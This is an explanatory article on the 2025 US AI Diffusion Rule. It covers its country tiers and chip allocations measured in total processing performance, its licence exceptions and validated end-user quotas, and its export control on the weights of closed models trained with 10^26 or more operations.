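# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: joint export controls on AI chips and model weights

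## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and how do US export controls work?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation on the export of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, under the title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". It required a government licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, exempted 18 allies and partners from most of that burden, and capped the computing power that most other countries could buy. It also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. No US export control had covered these weights before. In May 2025,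 two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It removed most of the rule's text from the regulations in November 2026.

Earlier chip controls had centred on China and a limited group of other countries. The new rule governed who could import advanced chips and how many, where buyers could install them, and how they had to secure them. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Harithas (2025) thought the rule might be the most ambitious exercise of "technological statecraft" in modern history. The government said it feared that increasingly capable models would help hostile states and groups build chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. In BIS's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework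 for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule was intended to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, while spreading American AI to everyone else.

### Licences, control categories and exceptions

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, and directs the President to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Commerce uses that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civil and military uses.

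BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit shows the broad field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter shows the kind of item: A for physical goods, D for software and E for technology, which here means technical information. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. BIS created a new entry for model weights, 4E091, which classes them as technical information about computing. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item's code, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

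A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. BIS reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and an executive order gives it 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 audit. Licence requirements can still apply after an item has left the United States. A buyer in one foreign country may need permission to send a chip to another country (a "reexport") or to hand it to someone else in the same country (an "in-country transfer").

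Under a presumption of approval, officials grant an export licence unless they find a reason not to, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant provides enough evidence to change their minds. The AI Diffusion Rule used both. Applications to ship chips to most countries had a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, after which BIS would apply a policy of denial. Applications for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial regardless of quantity.

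Exporters can also ship without applying for a licence if they meet the conditions of a licence exception. These conditions vary in strictness. BIS officials told GAO that such exceptions were not new and had already been used for farm exports to Cuba and for encryption products. Under a 2023 exception for certain chips bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries, exporters had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. BIS had received 66 such notifications by the time of GAO's audit.

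The White House's fact sheet for the AI Diffusion Rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that "no restrictions" would apply to chip sales to the 18 listed allies. In fact, the licence requirement covered allies such as Britain and Japan too, but an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization lifted it. To use the exception, the buyer had to sign a one-time certification promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the allied group without permission (BIS, 2025). "No restrictions" was therefore an overstatement, though the burden on an ordinary allied buyer was small.

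### How US law reaches goods made abroad

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. A law that covered only exports from the United States would not apply to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Dubai. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export controls to items made abroad if they are produced directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was itself made from such technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools or software, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

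A second test is where the item is going or who will receive it. In 2020, during the first Trump administration, BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In October 2022 it added a version for advanced computing chips bound for China. The AI Diffusion Rule extended that version to any destination.

It also created a version for model weights, in which BIS stretched the old concept considerably by treating a data centre as the "plant" and the AI chips inside it as the controlled equipment. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a sufficiently large closed model there on Nvidia chips, the resulting weights would fall under US export controls, even if no American took part in the training.

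### Weights, training and inference

An AI model of the kind the rule covered is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) quotes BIS's definition of weights as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". The developer finds good values for the weights by training the model. Chips run huge amounts of text or other data through it, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust each weight slightly, over and over.

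Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The rule's initial threshold for model weights was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that peak, 10^26 operations would take roughly 8,000 years on one chip, or three months on about 32,000 chips. This is why a government might treat large clusters of chips as a strategic good.

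A trained model's weights are stored in a file that is easy to move. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a cheap portable drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection can send it to another continent in a little over two hours. Export law has long covered such transfers. The EAR apply to software and technical information as well as goods, and they treat electronic transmission out of the country as an export. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay over $140 million for selling its tools to a Chinese military university, according to the Congressional Research Service.

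Because model weights are easy to copy, BIS included a warning for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. If a cloud company helped train a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the United States and the listed allies, BIS saw a substantial risk that the weights, "due to their digital nature", would be exported to a destination for which a licence was required. A cloud company that allowed such an export without a licence could be aiding and abetting a violation.

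The control on model weights covered copies of the model but did not restrict remote use. When someone in Jakarta types a question into an American chatbot, they receive an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's server.

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it needs chips too. To produce each word or piece of a word, a computer has to combine the input with the model's weights, typically billions of them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 13 of them to load one copy of the trillion-weight model above. An ordinary computer could in principle do the same calculations by reading the weights from its disk, but at five gigabytes a second, this would take more than three minutes per word if the model uses all its weights each time. A stolen file of weights is therefore close to useless without suitable chips, and with a few chips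 it can serve a few users. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies as automated workers, takes very large numbers of chips, which can't be copied the way weights can.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023, and the gap they left

The United States had been restricting the sale of AI chips to China for more than two years when the AI Diffusion Rule appeared. Sullivan had explained the reasoning in September 2022, saying that the United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, but would now seek as large a lead as possible in some of them, including advanced chips.

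BIS issued the first of these chip rules on 7 October 2022. It set technical limits above which a chip needed a licence for export to China, added licence requirements for items going into Chinese supercomputers, and restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, its best AI chips at the time. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, just enough to avoid the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 to build its language model.

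BIS tightened the rules on 17 October 2023. It began judging chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that does not depend on link speed, and by how densely they pack that power. This brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries to counter circumvention, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's analysis, *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply*. These countries included much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

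Buyers in many countries could still import H100s without a licence, which gave Chinese firms two ways to get the chips. One was diversion, in which a front company in a third country bought the chips and secretly sent them on. This was illegal, but BIS had to detect it before it could enforce the law. In 2023, CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reported that Chinese buyers were smuggling in restricted chips, and put the number of such chips in China at about 40,000 to 50,000.

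The other way was for a Chinese company to rent chips over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so renting them involved no export that the chip controls covered. In October 2023, BIS asked for public comments on cloud access for developing large AI models, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, but it left the matter unsettled.

Officials described the AI Diffusion Rule largely as a response to these problems. The White House said it would build on the 2022 and 2023 controls by "thwarting smuggling, closing other loopholes, and raising AI security standards", and Sullivan spoke of "serious circumvention". Later events support their view of the problem, though not necessarily their solution. In November 2026, under a different President, BIS (2026) issued a new rule against remote access to American chips through data centres in third countries.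 It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### An "interim final" rule and its dates

A US agency normally publishes a proposal, collects public comments, and then issues a final rule. With an interim final rule, the agency issues binding text and asks for comments at the same time. BIS had also used this form in 2022 and 2023, partly because a proposal would have given Chinese buyers months to stockpile. Companies complained to GAO that it left them no time to understand the rules or point out unintended consequences before BIS could enforce them.

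BIS partly addressed that complaint in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply for another 120 days, and the comment period ended on the same date. In the published rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS justified the delay on the grounds that the new requirements were global and affected a fast-moving industry. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that some licence exceptions and authorisations were available from the start so that firms able to move quickly could benefit.

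| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | BIS issued the rule, and it took effect | BIS |
| 15 January 2025 | The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | BIS |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it | GAO |
| 15 May 2025 | Date by which companies would have had to comply with most of the rule | BIS |
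| 15 January 2026 | Date by which they would have had to meet certain security terms | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | A new interim final rule took effect and removed most of the text, including ECCN 4E091 | Morrison Foerster |

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for the eighteen months between the announcement and the removal, but Commerce declined to enforce it.

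## How did the rule limit the number of chips each country could buy?

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted destinations into three groups, which most commentators call tiers 1, 2 and 3. Buyers in tier 1 could get chips freely, those in tier 2 could get them up to a cap, and those in tier 3 could get hardly any. There were several lawful ways around the cap, so a capped country could have ended up with many times its official amount.

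### Listed allies, capped countries and arms-embargoed countries

The most favoured group had 18 members besides the United States. Twelve were in Europe (Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), five were in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand), and the last was Canada. Buyers in all 18 could normally order as many chips as they liked under the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception. If a sale needed a licence, officials would review the application under a presumption of approval. Exporters had to send the buyer's certification to BIS only for very large customers, those receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s.

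BIS chose these countries because it judged that their governments had acted against diversion and that their firms would use advanced AI to further common security interests, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Harithas describes the list as a mix of intelligence partners, close NATO allies and centres of the chip industry, and notes that Poland and the Baltic states are missing.

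License applications for arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. This group consists of Macau and the countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cyprus, a member of the European Union. Lists of the group from Gibson Dunn and Trade Compliance Resource Hub, a trade law website, have 22 countries in common, but Gibson Dunn's also includes Cambodia and the other also includes Azerbaijan.

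The rule capped chip purchases by every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen. For each country, the presumption of approval lasted only until its allocation ran out.

How BIS treated a buyer depended on its location and on where the company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, had their headquarters. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely. Sweden was a listed ally, but chips for a Volvo data centre in Gothenburg would have faced the same presumption of denial as chips for Beijing. BIS used this test because it believed that Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The test also restricted companies with no link to China. For example, a Singaporean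 bank could not use the allied exception for its data centre in London.

The regulation was less clear about American companies building in a capped country, because two of its paragraphs overlapped. One gave a presumption of approval to companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, and the next applied the cap to shipments into a capped country. BIS explained in published guidance that chips licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's allocation. An American firm's chips in Malaysia would therefore have counted against Malaysia's allocation unless the firm took one of the other routes described below.

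### How BIS measured computing power

BIS set its limits in computing power because chips differ so much in what they can do. Its unit was total processing performance (TPP), the measure from its October 2023 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, the basic step in running a neural network. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

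The specification sheet in the University of Tübingen's *H100* lists the chip's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second "with sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. TPP uses the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, at 989.5 trillion operations or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second. The H100's TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because they are half as long and the chip processes them twice as fast.

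The cap applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to some less powerful ones with high computing power for their area. It did not apply to Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out. A capped country could therefore have bought any number of H20s without using its allocation. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its larger memory makes it quite good for inference. Powerful gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded 4,800 TPP, but another exception covered chips that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres.

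### The country allocation

Each capped country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 chips, which the White House rounded to 50,000. The allocation was not split by year, so a country could use all of it in the first few months, but would then have to wait until 2028 for more. Every capped country got the same amount, so India, with 1.4 billion people, got as much as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000.

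BIS planned to add up the TPP it licensed to each country from the start of 2025, ignoring chips exported earlier. Applicants had to file separately for each country, calculate the total TPP and attach a purchase order. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on the order, and the licence would usually last one year, compared with four for most export licences. These terms made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips it might never buy. BIS also set up a public dashboard to show how much of each allocation remained, though the version on its website dates from 15 January 2025.

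A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with the United States. According to the White House, these agreements would align the two countries' policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security. BIS created a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when the rule came out. Signing an agreement did not make a country a listed ally, and Rhodium Group notes that the rule contained no procedure for joining that group.

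Fifty thousand H100s was a lot of computing power in early 2025. Harithas estimates the price at about $1.25 billion and compares the allocation with the roughly 25,000 older A100 chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the allocation had more than six times the total TPP of that cluster.

Newer chips would have used up the allocation faster. Harithas calculates that it would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s, and describes this as a shrinking cap. The cap shrinks only in the number of chips, because 13,200 GB300s have the same TPP as 50,000 H100s. But as chips improved and companies in the United States built larger clusters, a fixed amount of TPP would become a smaller share of the world's computing power. BIS and three other departments planned to review allocations annually for the years after 2027, but the regulation contained no automatic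 increase before then.

### Small orders and chip manufacturing

Small buyers could avoid both the licence and the cap. An exception called Low Processing Performance let a buyer outside the arms-embargoed group receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall below this limit, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. In parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where buyers had needed a licence for any controlled chip since 2023, the exception made small purchases easier.

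The limit applied to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips and covered purchases from all suppliers combined, so a conglomerate could not raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify to the exporter that it had not already reached the limit, and the exporter had to pass the certification on to BIS within 30 days of shipment. For shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, the exporter had to notify BIS in advance. The exception covered only direct sales from abroad, so a distributor could not import chips under it and resell them locally.

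BIS confirmed when it announced the rule that low-volume orders did not count toward the country allocation. It also did not limit how many buyers in a country could use the exception. One buyer taking the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would accumulate about 5,100 H100s. Ten unrelated buyers doing the same would accumulate about 51,000, slightly more than the country's entire allocation. Most universities and hospitals would never want so many chips, but a smuggling network could have set up several companies with no visible common owner, each claiming its own quota. BIS would have had the companies' certifications, but would have had to discover on its own that they were connected.

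A separate exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covered private companies that developed, produced or stored the chips. For instance, a factory in Malaysia could receive chips and build them into servers for customers elsewhere. These shipments did not count toward the allocation either, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025). Companies using the exception could not train AI models on the chips.

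### National validated end users

A company that wanted far more than 1,700 chips a year could apply to become a validated end user. BIS then approved its data centres in advance, and the company no longer needed a licence for each shipment but had to accept demanding security terms. BIS had created this status for data centres in 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into a national and a universal form.

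The national form was open to companies from any country outside the arms-embargoed group, including capped countries. Each authorisation covered one company in one country, so a Gulf firm with data centres in both the United Arab Emirates and India would need two authorisations and would get a quota for each.

The quota grew over time. It started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and reached 5.064 billion in 2027. Both figures are exact multiples of 15,825, which suggests that BIS started from round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. In those terms the company could have:

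| Period | Maximum TPP installed | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.583 billion | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.899 billion | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.273 billion | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The ceiling rose by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter after that. It applied to all the chips a company had installed at the time, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the following quarter. Chips the company lost, sold or moved elsewhere no longer counted toward its total. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS intended the quotas to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

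From the second quarter of 2025, a single national validated end user could have more computing power than its host country's whole allocation, and by 2027 more than six times as much. This computing power did not count against the country's allocation. BIS illustrated this in its guidance with an imaginary company, ABC. Chips that ABC bought under ordinary licences counted against the host country's allocation, but once it became a national validated end user, it had its own quota.

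The regulation was inconsistent on whether the host government had to be involved. Under one passage, the United States "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a company. Another made companies from capped countries eligible only if their government had an arrangement with Washington. On the stricter reading, a company in a country without such an arrangement could not have obtained the status, however good its security.

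### Universal validated end users

The universal form was for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, and in practice it suited the large cloud companies best. A single authorisation let a company build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days.

BIS set percentage limits for these companies instead of a fixed quota. A company could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The calculation included all the controlled chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

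To use the full 25%, a company had to spread its chips over at least four capped countries, since three countries at 7% each come to only 21%. For every chip it installed in one capped country, it needed at least 13 elsewhere. A company planning a large data centre in Malaysia could therefore stay within the 7% limit by building more in the United States or an allied country. Harithas expected Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, to run into that limit.

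The number of chips this allowed depended on the company's size. Once a company owned the equivalent of about 713,000 H100s, its 7% share exceeded a country's entire allocation. The White House thought that 7% would probably amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, which implies a company with at least 2.9 million. This computing power did not count toward the country allocation either. Rhodium Group concluded that capped countries could get around the cap by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted.

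| Route into a capped country | Limit | In H100s | Counted toward the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000, or 100,000 with a government agreement | Yes |
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | No |
| Manufacturing exception | No fixed quantity; no AI training | None | No |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
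| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's computing power in one capped country, 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company | No |

### A worked example

Take a capped country whose government has no agreement with the United States. Suppose that by the end of 2027:

- companies without validated status have used the whole country allocation through ordinary licences;
- five small buyers have each taken the maximum under the low-volume exception in all three years;
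- BIS has approved one local company as a national validated end user, and it has filled its quota;
- one American cloud company with universal status, which owns the equivalent of 2 million H100s worldwide, has put 7% of them in the country.

| Route | Calculation | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million ÷ 15,832 | 49,900 |
| Five small buyers | 5 × 3 × 26.9 million ÷ 15,832 | 25,500 |
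| National validated end user | 5.064 billion ÷ 15,832 | 319,900 |
| American cloud company | 7% of 2 million | 140,000 |
| Total | | 535,300 |

The country could lawfully host nearly 11 times its allocation, with the local validated company accounting for about 60% of the total. A government agreement would allow up to 49,900 more. The table also omits chips that did not count toward these limits, such as H20s, gaming cards and chips imported before 2025. Chips shipped before 15 May 2025 could also be exempt from the new requirements if they arrived by 16 June, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

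The total depends heavily on the number of companies involved. For a country with *n* small buyers, *m* national validated end users, and universal validated end users that together own *F* H100s worldwide, the maximum at the end of 2027 is roughly:

49,900 + 5,100*n* + 320,000*m* + 0.07*F*

The regulation set no upper limit on *n*, *m* or *F*. A second national validated end user would bring the country in the example to about 855,000 H100s. The 790 million TPP limit therefore capped what companies without special status could buy under ordinary licences, but not the country's total.

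BIS could still have kept the total down by rejecting applications for national status and revoking the status of companies that broke the terms. It had less control over where a universal validated end user built, because one approval covered most of the world. However, the company had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre, and BIS reserved the right to require licences when the company moved chips between countries. The number of chips a capped country got would have depended more on how many companies BIS approved there than on the published allocation.

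## Which AI models did the weights control cover?

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that threshold by January 2025, so BIS was writing the control for the next generation of models. The number of models it would eventually cover depended on how companies counted operations and how good open-weight models became.

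### What counted as a training operation

The entry on the Commerce Control List is a single line: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Most of the detail is in the notes below it. "Parameters" means weights, so the entry did not cover the model's code or its architecture (the design of its calculations). BIS reasoned that an adversary might obtain or reconstruct those, but could not use the model without its weights.

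Operations are the arithmetic steps in pretraining (the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text) and in all later training, such as fine-tuning. Collecting and cleaning the training data does not count. The type of chip and how efficiently it runs do not affect the count, because it measures arithmetic rather than chip time.

BIS gave a worked example for a simple layer of a neural network with *N* weights. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a total, which takes 2*N* operations. It then works backwards through the layer to find how the error depends on each weight and each input, which takes another 4*N*. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes:

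training operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

In a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for these models *N* is roughly the number used per token. A trillion-weight model that used a tenth of its weights for each token could train on about 170 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

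The operations that a finished model performs for its users do not count toward the 10^26 threshold. Some models give better answers if they first work through a problem at length, but no amount of this work counts.

### Training data written by other models

A company can also train a small model on text that a larger one has produced, so that the small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities. Counting only the small model's own training would miss most of the computing power behind it. BIS therefore added a rule for synthetic data, with two steps:

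1. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single other model, the operations used to generate that data count too.
2. If the weights of that other model are also unpublished, the operations used to train it count as well.

Suppose a company trains a "student" model with 2 × 10^25 operations. Some of its training data comes from a "teacher" model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 10^24 to generate the data.

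| Teacher's weights | Share of the student's training that uses the teacher's unpublished data | What counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 50% | Student's training, data generation and teacher's training | 1.11 × 10^26 |
| Open | 50% | Student's training and data generation | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Closed | 8% | Student's training only | 2 × 10^25 |

Only the first student reaches the threshold, although the third might have learned nearly as much if the company chose its 8% well. If several closed models generated the data, the company had to add the training operations of only the largest. It never had to count the same operation twice, even if one early model had helped to train several later ones.

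The synthetic-data rule probably also applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training data by attempting many problems. BIS treated different saved versions of a model as one data-generating model, which suggests that the operations used for these attempts would count once training on them passed the 10% mark. But the notes do not mention reinforcement learning, so a company close to the threshold would have needed to ask BIS.

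The rule would also have been hard to apply across companies, because a developer that bought answers from another firm's closed model would not normally know how many operations were used to train it.

### The exclusion for open-weight models

The control did not apply to published weights. BIS generally leaves published information outside export controls, but it also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be less capable than the best closed ones because they had been trained with less computing power and because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, likewise found that most large open-weight models had been trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations.

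BIS also thought that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Independent researchers could study the models' safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products, such as translation software, that the large developers had no expertise in. BIS said the government would keep watching for greater risks from open models.

Because of the exclusion for published weights, an American company needed a licence to send the weights of a large closed model to one hospital in Switzerland, but not to post the same weights online for everyone, including the Chinese military. BIS stated in its security terms for data centres that nothing in them prevented intentional publication. Few companies would give away a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence, so the practical risk came from companies that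 already planned to publish.

People who adapted open models had some room as well. They could take a published model, train it further and keep the new weights private. The new weights stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a second figure, whichever was higher. On the most natural reading, the second figure is the moving threshold described below. That would also explain the first number, which is a quarter of 10^26. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10^25.)

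A model that passed this limit was covered only if its total training also reached 10^26 operations. If a company added 3 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 4 × 10^25, the total would be 7 × 10^25 and the company would need no licence. If the open model had been trained with 9 × 10^25, the same addition would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26 and the new weights would be covered.

### The moving threshold

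BIS saw little point in guarding a closed model if anyone could download an equally good one. A second exclusion therefore released closed models as open ones improved. To apply it, an official or a company would have to:

1. find the most capable published model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models);
2. estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods;
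3. compare that number with the operations used to train the closed model.

If the closed model had used fewer operations, its weights needed no licence under this control. BIS added that the number should not fall when training methods improved, so that a model that had left the control would not be covered again. The threshold at any time was therefore the larger of 10^26 and the highest estimate so far.

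Here is an invented example with two closed models, Alder (1.2 × 10^26 operations) and Birch (3 × 10^26).

| Event | Operations needed to match the best open model | Threshold | Closed models still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule begins | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Alder, Birch |
| A company publishes a stronger model | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Birch |
| Researchers publish a method that halves the cost of training | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Birch |
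| A company uses the method to publish a still stronger model | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Birch |
| Another company publishes a much stronger model | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | None |

A stronger open model would thus raise the threshold only if matching it took more operations than the existing threshold. In the fourth row, a stronger model is released but the threshold stays the same, because training a model to a given level of performance takes fewer operations by then.

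Foreign companies, like American ones, could raise the threshold by publishing a model's weights. If a Chinese developer published a model that would take 4 × 10^26 training operations to match, American companies could export the weights of closed models up to that size without a licence under 4E091. BIS accepted this because it expected increasingly powerful models to appear abroad whatever it did, and because thieves would have no reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

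In the rule's introduction, BIS said the exclusion covered closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the regulation itself compares models by the number of operations used to train them. A closed model trained wastefully could therefore need a licence even if it was worse than the best open model. A closed model that was better than the best open one could also avoid the requirement if its developer had used secret, efficient methods.

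Applying the exclusion also required judgement, because BIS did not list the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. One part of the regulation refers to an "aggregate" of scores and another to an "average". A company could classify its own model only by relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department that tested AI models. Otherwise it had to ask BIS for a classification. The exclusion would therefore have worked only if the government regularly updated its estimate.

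### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied to every destination. Applications faced a presumption of denial if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 listed allies. BIS reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once might have all the model's abilities permanently, and that a single leak could spread around the world.

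The rule treated covered model weights much more strictly than chips. A Swiss company could expect approval for several thousand H100s while Switzerland's allocation lasted, but if it applied for a covered model's weights, it faced the same presumption of denial as a company in China.

The only licence exception available for weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered companies based in the United States and the listed allies. It also covered their facilities in capped countries if those facilities met certain security standards. Recipients of weights did not have to provide a certification, unlike recipients of chips under the same exception. The exception did not cover any facility in an arms-embargoed country, even one owned by an American company.

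Export law also treats showing controlled technical information to a foreign national, even in the United States, as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so without an exemption these companies would have needed licences for much of their staff. BIS exempted permanent and regular employees of any citizenship, including Chinese citizens, if their company was headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. The exemption did not cover visiting researchers or short-term contractors.

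For an American developer with a covered model, the results were:

| Who receives the weights | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A French company, at a data centre in France | Licence exception |
| The developer itself, at its own data centre in Singapore | Licence exception, if the data centre meets the security standards |
| A Singaporean bank, in Singapore or London | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
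| A Chinese company, anywhere | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| An Indian engineer on the developer's permanent staff in California | No licence needed |

Foreign developers could face the same requirements, since weights trained abroad on American chips also fell under 4E091.

### How many models passed 10^26

In October 2024, Epoch AI's public dataset *Large-Scale AI Models* contained no model believed to have passed 10^26 operations. The first was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The weights control therefore covered no publicly known model when BIS issued it, although xAI and perhaps others were already training or testing models that would qualify.

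BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because, it said, weights of models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar models, so controlling them would achieve little. It also reported that government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS published no test results to support that expectation, and the models did not yet exist to be tested.

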